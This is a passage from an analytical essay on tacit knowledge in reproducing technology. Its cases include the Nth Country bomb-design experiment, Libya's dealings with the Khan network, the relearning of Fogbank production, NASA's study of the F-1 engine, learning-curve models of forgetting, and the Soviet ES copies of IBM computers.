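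Slow design work delays a bomb only if the material is ready first. In the final year, the British team was still struggling with both the design and the plutonium supply, so neither was clearly the cause of the delay. In Iraq, neither the design nor the material was ready by 1991. Livermore had no problem with material, but it was not trying to copy a bomb. MacKenzie and Spinardi's cases therefore show that programmes had to rediscover a lot, but not how much sooner they would have succeeded if someone had taught them.

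The two causes also overlap, because making fissile material takes skill too, as Iran's ruined centrifuges showed.

The hydrogen bomb followed a different pattern. Four countries went from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb after the United States, and three of them did it faster than the Americans had. This fits the designers' view that the fusion stage was easier to predict. MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that tacit knowledge may matter more for a country's first step than for later ones.

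### Why reinvention might be easier the next time

The history of these programmes also bears on MacKenzie and Spinardi's three qualifications to the uninvention argument. One is that an earlier success gives others knowledge that can't be taken back, including the knowledge that the task is possible. Before 1945, French, German and Soviet physicists were less confident than their British and American colleagues that a bomb was feasible. Hiroshima showed that it was, and Stalin made his modest research effort a top priority. Britain's test in 1952 then encouraged France, and China's in 1964 showed poorer countries that they might manage it too. The published American account also disclosed that both uranium and plutonium had worked, so a newcomer could safely concentrate on one.

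Another qualification is that people can acquire the relevant skills in other work. Engineers at nuclear power stations gain experience with radioactive metals and with calculating how neutrons behave, and armies and mining companies employ specialists in explosives. Khariton had done wartime research on conventional explosives. Carrigan found that successful nuclear states sent their own scientists abroad, often to civilian laboratories, and then brought them home. For example, five South African laboratory heads trained at Argonne in the United States, and at least one later ran South Africa's Atomic Energy Board. Carrigan also found that these states almost never recruited foreigners for significant work. Dennis mentions a possible exception, Iran, which appeared to have brought in a former Soviet weapons scientist as an instructor.

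A country or terrorist group might, however, settle for a crude bomb. Most known programmes aimed for an advanced arsenal, with the first bomb as a step towards it. They also had little reason to economise on design when the fissile material had cost so much. Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, argued in the 1970s that someone who obtained fissile material could make a crude weapon fairly easily. Teller dismissed the idea, and Taylor later co-authored a study that put more emphasis on the need for experienced people. MacKenzie and Spinardi could not rule out a low-skill route, since nobody is known to have tried it, though they thought South Africa had taken some short cuts.

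### The Nth Country Experiment

In 1964 Livermore began an experiment to find out whether newcomers could design a bomb from published sources. The National Security Archive (2025) has collected the declassified records, which are heavily redacted. The experiment began with David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had recently finished their doctorates. Robert Selden joined in 1965 and continued with Dobson after Pipkorn left. None of the three had worked on nuclear weapons. They could use the laboratory's computers but no classified information, and they communicated with the supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody could give them hints through facial expressions.

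The organisers expected the work to take a year, but it took about three, part-time, and ended in April 1967 with a "hypothetical test" of the design. After a briefing tour of government agencies, Dobson and Selden learned from an experienced Livermore designer that their bomb would have exploded with a force comparable to the one dropped on Hiroshima. They might have finished sooner with the easier of two approaches, but they chose the harder one, partly because they found it more interesting. Two critics at the time observed that a real government might care more about quick results.

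This is strong evidence that able physicists could design a first bomb without being taught by anyone who had built one. But James Frank, who edited the laboratory's report, put these three in the top quartile of American physicists with doctorates, and doubted that just any three would have succeeded. Unlike the scientists at Los Alamos, they also knew that a bomb was possible and could read two decades of new literature on explosives and reactors.

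Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) concludes that the limiting factor was fissile material, not know-how. That goes too far, because the experiment covered only design. Nobody built the bomb or produced plutonium for it. The students assumed that their imaginary country had the necessary laboratories, factories and several hundred workers, which is where the Soviet and British programmes had struggled.

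Nautilus reports that when the participants wanted a test, they described it in writing, and anonymous bomb designers calculated the result and sent it back. This spared them much of the work of getting apparatus to run and deciding whether to trust its readings. Experienced designers also judged whether the finished design would have worked, whereas a country working alone would have had to rely on its own judgment or explode a bomb.

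The experiment and the Soviet case are consistent because the experiment required only a design. Three people with a library could produce a credible one in three years, but Khariton's team, which started with a proven design, still needed four years and a new industry to build the bomb.

### Libya and the Khan network

Libya bought both equipment and documents from a smuggling network led by the Pakistani nuclear official A. Q. Khan. The fullest account is *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008), a report by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate.

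Khan first offered to sell centrifuge technology to Libya in 1984, but the Libyans declined because they thought it too demanding for their science and industry. *Libya Adds New Pieces to Its Nuclear History* (Crail) explains that they originally told inspectors their dealings with Khan began in 1995, and admitted to the earlier contacts only after members of the network gave a different account. In the meantime, a foreign expert had spent about a decade helping Libyan technicians develop a centrifuge, without producing one that worked. Personal contact was evidently not enough here, though it is not clear from the records how good a teacher the expert was.

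In 1997 the network delivered 20 assembled centrifuges and parts for 200 more. Libya got a single machine to run successfully by October 2000. It then began to link centrifuges into the groups needed for enrichment, but had completed none by April 2002, when it moved the equipment for security reasons. It had also ordered 10,000 machines of a more advanced type. Large shipments of parts began arriving in December 2002, but none included rotating parts.

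The network also supplied documents on how to design and make a nuclear weapon. Libya said it never worked on them, and the IAEA found no sign that it had. The agency concluded that Libya could not have designed or manufactured the components. Libya gave up the programme in December 2003.

Libya owned nuclear hardware and documents but lacked the capability to use them. It is not a clean test of copying from documents, because nobody tried to build the weapon and the centrifuge parts were incomplete. The Washington Institute reports that a lack of expertise severely limited Libya's use of its research centre, even for ordinary nuclear research. Libya may also have lacked the will to build a weapon. Montgomery suggests in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* that the programme may have been partly a bargaining chip.

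Montgomery argues that Khan's help slowed his customers down. Khan had stolen the original centrifuge plans from Urenco, a European company that had already abandoned the design. The plans were incomplete and inaccurate, and they didn't explain why the designers had chosen particular materials and tolerances. Someone who does not know the reason for a tolerance cannot tell when it is safe to relax it, as British laser builders discovered with their electrodes. The shared parts also made the buyers easier for intelligence agencies to track.

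North Korea had more success with the network's technology. It chose a better design and was probably making the parts itself by 2009. The same source of information was therefore much more useful to a country that could manufacture what it described.

### How large an obstacle?

Dennis reviewed the history in 2013 for a CIA journal and called a lack of tacit knowledge a "show slower", not a show stopper. He expects a programme without it to fail more often at first, cost more and take longer, which gives other governments time to respond. He suggests they try to disrupt the programme's learning as well as its supply of materials. His nuclear cases rely heavily on MacKenzie and Spinardi, so his agreement with them is not independent confirmation. He does add an example from the 1930s, when physics laboratories often could not build a cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, without someone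 who had trained with its inventor at Berkeley. He notes that companies now sell particle accelerators, so this kind of obstacle can disappear.

Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) that better tools and wider access to information have put centrifuges for enriching uranium within reach of even developing countries. He studied 21 centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, he said that the technical barrier had faded during the 1970s and 1980s, and that more than a dozen countries had developed centrifuges independently. If he is right, a lack of contact with experienced builders cannot be much of an obstacle to enriching uranium, though he was not discussing how hard it is to build the bomb itself.

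Montgomery cites an estimate by Kemp that Pakistan took six years to develop its centrifuge from Khan's plans, while countries that developed simpler machines themselves took two years on average. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of copying, because Pakistan's machine was also more complicated. But it suggests that a country may do better to learn on a simple machine of its own than to copy a complicated one.

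Kemp still sees one difficult requirement, knowing how to run a research and development programme. He thinks Libya, and possibly Iraq, failed because they lacked this knowledge. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer reached a similar conclusion from archives and interviews in her book on the two countries. According to the Wilson Center's *Unclear Physics*, state capacity was crucial to both outcomes, and Iraq came close while Libya did not. This explanation competes with the idea that the two countries merely lacked particular technical skills. Knowing how to run a programme is closer to what Sims called transactional knowledge.

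## Fogbank and the F-1 engine: restarting discontinued production

An organisation that tries to make something it used to make has advantages that most copiers of lasers and bombs lacked. It owns the old documents, no rival is hiding anything from it, and it can often take apart a surviving specimen. If it fails, secrecy is therefore unlikely to be the reason. In the 2000s, the NNSA needed to produce Fogbank, a secret warhead material, after a gap of more than ten years. Around 2013, NASA engineers re-examined the F-1, the engine that lifted the Saturn V moon rocket, to see what they could learn for a new launcher.

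### A material that the plant could no longer make

The W76, a warhead for submarine missiles, contains Fogbank, a material whose composition the government has never disclosed. According to TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, experts mostly think it is an aerogel, an extremely light solid full of gas, which sits between the fission and fusion stages.

The Y-12 plant in Tennessee made Fogbank in the 1980s. TWZ says the production building closed when the last W76 was completed in 1989, while the NNSA has said the decision to stop production came in the early 1990s. Only a small pilot plant, used for test quantities, survived. In 2000 the NNSA began a programme to keep the W76 in service for another 20 to 30 years, for which it needed Fogbank again.

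The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) that few records of the process existed and that almost all the staff who knew how to make the material had retired or left. The NNSA knew this and ranked Fogbank among the programme's highest risks. It planned to open a new plant two years before full production to give staff time to relearn the process. Meanwhile, they would practise in the pilot plant, and the NNSA would consider a substitute that was easier to make.

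The new plant was due to start work in March 2005 but opened about a year late. Y-12 had not built a manufacturing facility for 30 years, and the NNSA and its contractor disagreed about which safety rules applied. The NNSA also stopped funding the pilot plant in 2003, because it had moved the money to other weapons, and resumed only in 2004. The staff still learned from the shortened trial that certain techniques greatly affected the quality of the product.

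The NNSA had dropped the substitute early on, partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again. In its own review of an earlier warhead refurbishment, the NNSA described the assumption "we did it before so we can do it again" as often wrong.

In March 2007 the NNSA found problems in the final batches of Fogbank. It declared a "Code Blue", which gave the material priority across the laboratories and plants, but the first refurbished W76, due in September 2007, was not ready until September 2008. GAO put the extra cost at $69 million: $22 million to solve the production problems, $23 million to develop a substitute after all, and $24 million to keep the assembly plant in Texas on standby. Some accounts give $92 million because they count the $23 million twice.

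### The impurity

Los Alamos explained the cause in a 2009 article in its *Nuclear Weapons Journal*, "Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained". Staff had reconstructed the process from historical records and carried it out in a plant that met modern health and safety requirements. As TWZ recounts, the problem was that the new material was purer than the original. The old purification method had left behind an impurity that a later step depended on, and the new method removed too much of it. Staff then worked out how much of the impurity the process needed, added it in a separate step and monitored it.

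The original makers had seen similar failures in their own production, but they had not known that the impurity mattered and never documented, tested or controlled it. In Collins's terms this was unrecognized knowledge, as when some laser builders copied a short electrical lead without knowing why.

Better records alone might therefore not have prevented the failure. A careful chemist writing a manual in the 1980s would have described how to purify the ingredients but would have had no reason to warn against purifying them too well. The retired staff could not have given that warning either, although they might have recognised a bad batch sooner or remembered the earlier failures. A full description of the old purification method would have helped only if the new staff had followed it exactly, and people designing a modern plant usually try to improve on a method that looks crude. Chemical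 analyses of the old ingredients would probably have been more useful than better instructions, because the new staff could have checked their own ingredients against them.

The NNSA denied the often-repeated story that the United States forgot how to make part of its own bomb. In a set of questions and answers reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), it said that it had not lost the recipe, and that it had met the usual trouble of starting to produce a complicated material, made worse by retirements. This contradicts GAO's wording, but the two accounts are compatible if the NNSA had a recipe that was not enough to produce usable Fogbank. The NNSA also has a point about the trouble being normal, since the first makers had run into it too.

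It is harder to say how much of the delay came from lost knowledge. GAO mostly blamed management, and noted that the plant opened late by almost exactly as long as the warhead was delayed. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argued that poor planning mattered at least as much as the lack of trained staff. But the late opening mattered so much because it halved the time set aside for relearning the process. Experienced workers might have needed far less time and still met the deadline.

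People on both sides of the argument over new warheads have used Fogbank to support their case. The Center did not doubt that Senator Jon Kyl had thought about how to use it to press for new weapons and facilities, but said his proposals grew out of a much wider set of issues. NukeWatch, a group that favours disarmament, recalls in *Curating the Stockpile* that Fogbank had served as an argument for designing new warheads. It takes the Los Alamos article as proof that existing programmes are good enough and that Fogbank simply needed some emphasis. That conclusion is too optimistic, because the NNSA had treated Fogbank as a leading risk from the start and still missed its deadline.

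### Why the NNSA wanted an exact copy

The NNSA could not explode a W76 to test the new Fogbank, so it could only show that the material met its design requirements. The Navy had preferred Fogbank to a substitute because weapons containing it had worked in nuclear tests, and in 2000 the computer models at Los Alamos were not good enough to show that another material would behave the same way. The safest course was to match the old material as closely as possible, including features that nobody had chosen. By 2007 the models had improved enough for the NNSA to seriously consider the substitute.

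Another discontinued material caused trouble in the B61 bomb, according to GAO. Tests indicated that an old plastic part could not be reused under some conditions, so the NNSA spent $11 million trying to develop a better plastic, but could not get it to keep its shape. The military then decided it no longer needed the bomb to work in those conditions. The NNSA went back to the old plastic, which it no longer made, and took it out of retired bombs. It had enough partly because the government had cut the number of bombs due for refurbishment by about two-thirds, so the NNSA never had to relearn how to make the plastic.

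### The Saturn V's engine

Ars Technica's *How NASA brought the monstrous F-1 “moon rocket” engine back to life* (2013) reports that the Apollo programme's documents, including the design documents for the Saturn V and its F-1 engines, remain on file. The popular story that nobody could rebuild the Saturn V because NASA lost or destroyed the plans is therefore wrong.

The Saturn V's first stage had five F-1s, which together produced 7.68 million pounds of thrust. By 2013 NASA was planning a rocket of similar size, the Space Launch System. But nobody at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama had real experience with such large engines burning kerosene and liquid oxygen, according to the same article, quoted in *Resurrecting part of Saturn V* (Bayou Renaissance Man, 2013).

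The drawings specified the parts the designers wanted but left out much of what had happened on the factory floor. Engineers had drawn up the F-1 under heavy deadline pressure and without computerised design tools, and workers then built each engine by hand. A senior engineer at Marshall described the old engines as "sewn together with arc welders", with thousands of welds where a modern manufacturer would use precision castings. Every engine had its own undocumented quirks, including whatever the welders had done to make the parts fit and work. Someone could have written down many of those adjustments at the time, but the welders' manual skill would have been much harder to describe.

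The Marshall engineers turned to surviving engines, including one from the Smithsonian's National Air and Space Museum. They concentrated on the gas generator, which burns propellant to drive the pump that feeds the main engine. *Blast from the Past* explains that this is a logical place to begin because engineers often design the gas generator early and use it to size the rest of the engine. The generator was also small enough to test at Marshall.

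The team cleaned the old parts and measured them by structured-light scanning, in which a camera records how patterns of light fall on a surface and a computer turns the images into a three-dimensional model. They made the new parts for the test by selective laser melting, a form of metal 3D printing, according to the NASA release carried by SpaceRef. The team fired the gas generator for 20 seconds on 10 January 2013, as recorded in NASA's *Saturn V F-1 Gas Generator Hot-fire Test*, and fired it again two weeks later. Modern instruments measured the temperature and pressure of the hot gas.

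The scans captured the part as the workers had left it, including any departures from the drawing, but could not show which departures mattered. The firings showed how well the part performed. The team wanted to know which parts a modern factory could make more cheaply, not how to weld like the original workers, which neither method could have taught them. Airport Technology describes a later series of tests on the same stand, in which NASA fired a 3D-printed gas generator and compared it with the original.

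Printing the part instead of welding it is what Collins calls a "turnkey" way of dealing with a scarce skill. The Fogbank team had also replaced an old method with a modern one, and unknowingly removed something essential. Engineers can check for that kind of mistake in a gas generator by firing it.

The F-1 work is encouraging about one component, but NASA did not build a complete new engine. The main combustion chamber would have been a harder test. In the original programme, unstable combustion there destroyed engines, and the developers fixed the problem largely by trial and error. Their successors had the resulting design on file, but might have had to repeat some of that trial and error if they changed it.

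### Measuring how fast experience fades

Fogbank and the F-1 can't show how quickly an organisation loses its ability to make something, because each was examined only after many years. Economists have tried to measure the rate from factory records. They start from the learning curve, the tendency of each unit to take less labour as a producer gains experience. In 1936 the aircraft engineer T. P. Wright reported that the labour needed to build an airframe fell by about 20% every time cumulative output doubled. As a formula:

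L ∝ E^(−b)

where L is the labour per unit, E is experience, and b is about 0.32 for a 20% learning rate, because 2^(−0.32) is 0.8.

In the simplest version, experience is just the number of units built so far, so it can never fall. Lanier Benkard (2000), in *Learning and Forgetting*, found that this did not fit the Lockheed L-1011, a wide-bodied airliner of which the company built 250. Labour per plane fell at first, then rose again after output dropped in the mid-1970s. Benkard therefore let experience fade:

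E(t) = δE(t−1) + q(t)

Here q(t) is the number of planes built in month t, and δ is the share of experience that lasts from one month to the next. Benkard estimated δ at about 0.96, a loss of 4% a month. At that rate, only about 61% of the experience remains after a year, and half after 17 months.

Suppose a factory stops completely for 24 months. It would retain 0.96²⁴, or about 38%, of its experience. With Wright's 20% learning rate, the first planes after the restart would take 0.38^(−0.32), or about 1.37, times as much labour as the last ones before the stop.

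Under the same formula, a producer that builds at a steady rate never accumulates experience equal to more than 25 months of output, because at that point it forgets as much each month as it learns. If it permanently halves its output, its experience eventually halves too, and labour per unit rises by 25% even though production never stops. A factory that had reached the 25-month limit, stopped for two years and then resumed at its old rate would need nearly four years to regain 90% of its former experience.

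These are illustrations, not forecasts. The 20% rate is Wright's, not Benkard's estimate for the L-1011, and L-1011 production slowed but had no two-year halt. A rise in labour also doesn't prove that people forgot anything, because Lockheed introduced a new version of the plane, and Benkard found that experience carried over only partly between versions. A company that lays off workers and moves others to unfamiliar jobs can also lose experience, as the formula defines it, even if every individual remembers everything.

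The best-known earlier estimate of forgetting was much higher. In *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings* (1990), Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple studied the American shipyards that built Liberty ships, the standard cargo ships of the Second World War. They estimated that only about 3% of a yard's experience would survive a year without production, a figure that was always hard to believe. Peter Thompson used fuller data on the shipyards in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (2007) and found much slower forgetting. Forgetting is difficult to isolate in such records, because a yard also becomes less productive when it switches to another type of ship or loses its best workers.

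The curves are also based on the assumption that the factory can still make the product, and they estimate only how much labour it will take. That assumption is reasonable for an airliner built from complete drawings by a company that has never stopped building it. The curves would not have predicted the NNSA's trouble with Fogbank, where extra labour was useless until somebody found the impurity.

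### Making plutonium pits again

The largest American restart now under way is that of plutonium pit production. From 1952 to 1989, the Rocky Flats plant in Colorado made most of the pits still in the stockpile, at times more than 1,000 a year. Los Alamos restarted production and made about 30 pits for one type of warhead between 2007 and 2011, then stopped. In October 2024, the NNSA certified the first pit for a new warhead, the W87-1. The law requires at least 80 pits a year by 2030. Under a plan announced in 2018, Los Alamos would make 30 of them and a new plant in South Carolina the other 50. The NNSA has acknowledged that it will miss the 2030 date.

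Pit makers have far better records than the Fogbank team had. *Raiders of the Lost Archive* (Coggeshall 2020) describes hundreds of boxes of Rocky Flats records in a Denver vault, including laboratory notebooks, welding procedures and technical illustrations. Los Alamos also had its own experience with plutonium, so its staff were better prepared than most newcomers to understand the documents.

Builders have had to construct or refit plutonium facilities under much stricter safety rules than those at Rocky Flats, and a shortage of buildings and equipment would slow even a fully trained workforce. The slow pace therefore does not show that the records have failed. The number of pits that fail inspection, and how often nobody can explain why, would be better evidence of missing know-how.

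The NNSA needs other old products besides pits. According to TWZ, Allison Bawden, a GAO director, told Congress in March 2020 that future weapons would require explosives the NNSA had not produced at scale since 1993. She cited Fogbank as the precedent.

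## Soviet copies of IBM and DEC computers

In the late 1960s the Soviet Union and its allies set out to build a family of computers that could run programs written for IBM's System/360. They called it the Unified System, or ES from its Russian initials, and informally Ryad, meaning "row" or "series". Soviet physicists had relied on a spy to copy the American atomic bomb, but much of what the computer engineers needed was openly available, because IBM distributed manuals and programs to customers worldwide, and a copy of a program contains everything in the original.

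The manuals described the System/360's architecture, which is the machine as a programmer sees it: its instructions, how it represents data and how it communicates with other devices. Engineers can build the same architecture from quite different circuits, so copying it is a different task from copying the factory processes that produce chips and disk drives.

### Why the planners chose IBM

*Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer* (Goodman, 1979) defines technology as the know-how to design, build, maintain and use a product, not the product itself. The Soviet Union had a good deal of this know-how, and in 1951 it became the first country in continental Europe with a working stored-program computer. But by the mid-1960s its factories were making several lines of computers that could not run one another's programs. Customers had to maintain the machines themselves, and their modifications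 could prevent even two machines of the same model from sharing programs.

IBM announced the System/360 in 1964. Its models differed in size and speed but ran the same programs, so customers could move to a larger model without rewriting their software. The nearest Soviet equivalents, the Ural-11, -14 and -16, were only partly compatible with one another.

In January 1967 a commission under the mathematician Anatoly Dorodnitsyn recommended the System/360 architecture so that the new computers could use IBM's existing software. This account comes from the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *Historic Review on the ES Computers Family*, a memoir by Victor Przhijalkovskiy, chief designer of the series from 1977 to 1990. Goodman estimates that IBM and its customers had spent several billion dollars and tens of thousands of person-years on the software. A Moscow institute had also found that System/360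 programs took up a third to two-thirds as much memory as similar programs on Soviet machines.

Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3*, reports that a senior Soviet official leaked the decision around 1964, which would be almost as soon as IBM announced the System/360. The memoir's detailed chronology makes 1967 a more likely date for the decision, though some officials may have favoured IBM earlier.

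In 1969 Bashir Rameev, who had designed the Ural computers and now led the ES software work, proposed copying the System 4 made by the British firm International Computers Limited (ICL), or a similar machine from Siemens. Both firms used a design licensed from the American company RCA, which had adopted IBM's System/360 architecture. Rameev argued that such machines were already in the Soviet Union, that their technology was easier to obtain, and that the European firms were willing to help. ICL offered better access to people than IBM did, although IBM's documents were better.

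Rameev's opponents replied that IBM's system was better developed and more popular, and that a change would waste work already done. V. K. Levin, the deputy chief designer, writes in his memoir *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part I)*, published by the Russian Virtual Computer Museum, that IBM's documentation was nearly complete and that ordinary Soviet bookshops sold translated manuals. The government considered buying licences from ICL and Siemens, but did not provide the foreign currency in time. In December 1969 ministers and leading scientists decided to keep the IBM architecture. Rameev and his ally Mikhail Sulim, a deputy minister, then left the project.

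Levin thinks historians have made too much of this quarrel, because the rival designs were so similar. That is a fair point about the architecture, but a partnership with ICL might also have brought British engineers into Soviet laboratories, whereas working from manuals would not.

Some designers objected to the plan. Sergei Lebedev, who designed the BESM-6, the fastest Soviet computer of the time, saw little use in compatibility between large and small machines because he expected them to solve different kinds of problem, so nobody would need to move programs between them. Kuzminskiy (2023) finds the lack of interest at Lebedev's institute understandable, because the early ES models were slower than the BESM-6 and not intended mainly for scientific work. Kuzminskiy also says that Dorodnitsyn opposed copying IBM in late 1969, whereas Przhijalkovskiy lists him among the people who made the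 decision. Dorodnitsyn may have changed his mind since 1967, or argued against the plan and lost.

In *How IBM Won* (2025), a study of declassified archives, Bodrova and Kalinov are more critical than the memoirists. They conclude that ministries put their own interests first, and that the leadership did not see how important the computer industry was and ignored other options from leading scientists. This is a useful check on Przhijalkovskiy and Levin, who were defending a project they had helped run. But even if the decision was made poorly, the rejected options might not have worked.

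### Building a System/360 from Soviet parts

The designers first had to adopt the eight-bit byte, the unit in which the System/360 handled text. The BESM-6 used six bits and the Minsk-32, a common data-processing machine, used seven. The larger byte needed more hardware. To keep the machines small, the designers counted on integrated circuits, which put several components on one chip, but the Soviet Union was not yet mass-producing them in 1967.

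The new hardware had to carry out IBM's instructions. Most of the early ES models did this with microprograms, stored sequences of small steps that move data between particular components. IBM's microprograms were practically useless on Soviet hardware because they were written for components that ran at different speeds. The CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980) suggests that the designers of the ES-1020 tried to use them anyway, and that this may have caused the machine's early failures. The designers eventually wrote new microprograms that produced the same results by different steps.

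The chips were harder to copy. As with the TEA laser, a correct circuit diagram was not enough. Soviet factories tried to reproduce a family of circuits from Texas Instruments, and their first published circuit diagrams were identical to the American ones. But one transistor tended to saturate, which made it slow to switch off. American manufacturers dealt with this by adding gold to exactly the right part of the chip. Soviet factories apparently could not do this, so they added an extra transistor.

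Western publications could also mislead Soviet designers. Moscow's ES-1050 used circuit boards with twelve layers, while American designers typically used no more than four for the same number and type of components. CIA analysts thought that enthusiastic articles about multilayer boards had influenced the Soviet designers, who may not have realised that American enthusiasm had faded. Every added layer increased the share of faulty boards. Engineers in regular contact with American manufacturers would probably have heard about this. Some ES-1050s barely worked for long periods after installation.

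Software was easier to copy but still took a lot of work. Levin recalls in *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part II)* that the project sent programmers to East Germany in 1970 to use an IBM computer, and that its Moscow institute got a second-hand System/360 in 1971. The programmers eventually reproduced all the main features of IBM's two principal operating systems. Western experts thought the copying took about as long as IBM had needed to write the originals.

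The CIA gave several reasons. The hardware differed from IBM's in many small ways, and young programmers found the work tedious. They also lacked experience integrating and testing large software systems, which is hard to learn from publications. Even after translating IBM's operating systems, they often did not understand why IBM had structured them that way. Some computer operators needed English dictionaries because the Soviet versions kept IBM's English commands and messages.

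The early model most compatible with IBM's machines was the East German ES-1040, which ran an unmodified IBM operating system. A Hungarian attempt to run an IBM program on the ES-1020 had failed. The East Germans had already been copying the System/360 on their own, and they had more contact with Western technology, especially in West Germany. This fits the pattern of better-connected groups making better copies, but East Germany also had more skilled manufacturers, so contact may not be the main reason.

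### What the factories could not reproduce

The best evidence of how much the chips mattered is the ES-1032, a Polish machine finished in 1974. It had the same architecture as the Soviet models but used genuine Texas Instruments chips. Przhijalkovskiy says the Soviet equivalents performed half as well and did not include the more complex circuits. The ES-1032 fitted its processor, memory and input-output channels into one cabinet, while the Soviet ES-1022 and ES-1033 needed three. It was more than twice as fast as the ES-1022. The ES-1033 was slightly faster than the Polish machine but used 40 kilovolt-amperes (kVA) of power, compared with 23. The Poles had also used better circuit boards and semiconductor memory, so the chips do not explain the whole difference.

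Soviet chips were unreliable partly because the chemical industry could not consistently supply the plastic that sealed their cases. Disk drives needed magnetic varnish, precision bearings and high-quality metal plates, all of which were scarce. According to Goodman, the weakest part of the Unified System was its peripherals, the devices that store data or move it in and out of a computer. In 1973 customers could order only about half of the models the project had announced.

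The CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computer Program* (1973) observed that having an IBM machine to examine might help engineers make a prototype sooner but would not reduce the effort of moving from prototype to mass production. CIA analysts estimated that 3,000 small ES computers would need 50–60 million integrated circuits and 10,000 disk units. In 1972 Soviet factories made 30–40 million integrated circuits for all purposes and hardly any disk units.

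A lack of tacit knowledge was not the only cause of these difficulties. Western export controls kept the Soviet Union from buying complete chip factories, although it did get some of the equipment. *Selling the Russians the Rope?*, an American study of technology transfer, notes that critics thought the controls focused too much on products and too little on skills. The ES project partly supports this criticism, because the CIA found that the project's designers had gained more from IBM's technical information than from studying its hardware. But the controls on factory equipment probably did hinder Soviet production of chips and disks.

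Poor maintenance had more to do with incentives than with a lack of tacit knowledge. Planners judged a factory mainly by how many processors it built, so its managers had little reason to use skilled staff for repairs. A replacement part that took hours or days to arrive in the United States could take a year in the Soviet Union. Goodman cites a report about an institute in Uzbekistan that had kept an ES-1020 for three years in a room without air conditioning. The computer overheated and ran for three hours a day instead of the standard fifteen, although the institute could have recognized the need for cooling without tacit knowledge.

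### Whether "clone" is the right word

People who studied the project disagreed about how to describe the result. The CIA's 1973 assessment called the series a "direct copy" of the System/360. Davis and Goodman (1978), in *The Soviet Bloc's United System of Computers*, called it "effectively a reverse engineering". A year later Goodman, writing alone, preferred "effective functional duplication". He pointed out that the ES engineers had not copied IBM's components or manufacturing methods in detail, and that nobody had copied a large computer that closely.

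Goodman's later wording fits the evidence best. No ES computer exactly matched any IBM model in speed and memory. Some features of the ES-1040 had no equivalent in a comparable Western machine, though others followed IBM closely. Engineers relied more on documents than on finished machines, so "reverse engineering" is also misleading if it is taken to mean that they mainly worked backwards from a finished machine.

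"Clone" is a reasonable word for the ES computers if it means, as it later did for personal computers, a machine that runs another maker's programs on its own hardware. Even by that definition, the series was only a partial clone, because the Hungarian ES-1010 followed a French design and the Czechoslovak model was not fully compatible. Levin denies that the project was a direct copy and says it adopted an international standard. Western and Japanese companies did the same, and Goodman considers the Japanese the most successful, but those companies could make or buy much better components.

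### The SM minicomputers

In 1974 the commission that ran the ES project also took on small computers. It chose the PDP-11, a minicomputer from the American firm Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), as the model for a new series called SM, from the Russian for "small system". Przhijalkovskiy says the reasons were the same as for choosing IBM. The SM-4 was modeled on the PDP-11, and later machines on its successor, the VAX. Goodman thought that some SM models were based on Hewlett-Packard designs instead.

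Levin recalls that networks worked much better when SM-4s handled communications and the larger ES machines did the heavy computing. His old institute showed no interest in such combinations because they did not fit its established practice of adapting IBM software. This is one person's recollection, but it suggests that copying IBM had begun to limit which problems the designers thought were worth solving.

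### How far behind, and how many

The table pairs the first four ES models with the IBM models the CIA matched them to in 1973. Soviet-bloc completion dates and production totals come from Przhijalkovskiy. The Western dates are for whole computer families, not individual models, and the lag is the time from the family's first delivery to the end of the copy's development.

| Original | Announced | First delivered | Copy | Development finished | Lag (years) | Number built |
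|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM 360/30 | 1964 | 1965 | ES-1020 | 1971 | 6 | 755 |
| IBM 360/40 | 1964 | 1965 | ES-1030 | 1972 | 7 | 436 |
| IBM 360/50 | 1964 | 1965 | ES-1040 | 1973 | 8 | – |
| IBM 360/65 | 1964 | 1965 | ES-1050 | 1973 | 8 | 87 |
| IBM System/370 | 1970 | 1971 | ES-1035 | 1977 | 6 | 2,138 |
| IBM System/370 | 1970 | 1971 | ES-1060 | 1977 | 6 | 315 |
| DEC PDP-11 | 1970 | 1970 | SM series | By 1979 | Up to 9 | – |

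The production totals cover only Soviet and Bulgarian factories, so they leave out the East German ES-1040. Customers waited longer than the table suggests, because factories could not always make a computer once its design was finished. The Minsk plant delivered a first small batch of ES-1020s in early 1972, but the model went back for redesign within two months.

A senior planner had promised 12,000 to 15,000 computers with integrated circuits for 1971 to 1975, but by the end of 1975 Soviet and Bulgarian factories had built 1,025 ES machines. At the official exchange rate, an early model, the ES-1030, cost about $1.24 million, nearly five times as much as the IBM model it resembled, though official rates are a poor guide to real costs.

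Production then grew quickly, and the factories eventually built 16,919 ES computers. Earlier Soviet designs had sold in much smaller numbers: 3,906 for the whole Minsk line, 454 for the BESM-6 and 325 for the Ural-11, -14 and -16. But IBM had built more than 35,000 System/360s by 1970, before the Soviet bloc finished developing its first ES model.

### The cost of permanent following

Copying cannot start until the original appears, and by then its maker is usually working on a successor. Soviet designers needed at least three years to develop an average computer, and its main components were out of date by the time it reached customers. In 1980 the CIA estimated that the Soviet bloc had been about seven years behind the West in the mid-1970s. It predicted that in the late 1980s the bloc would be using machines comparable to Western ones of the early 1970s, which implies a lag of about 15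 years.

The commitment to IBM was also hard to reverse. Once customers had programs that depended on the architecture, every new ES model had to follow IBM's changes or make those programs less useful. The designers could have given the first ES computers their own version of virtual memory, which lets programs use disk storage as if it were main memory. But IBM's operating systems would not have run on those machines, so the designers waited and followed IBM's method. Meanwhile, IBM was moving parts of its operating systems into proprietary microprograms, so less of what the designers needed to copy was public.

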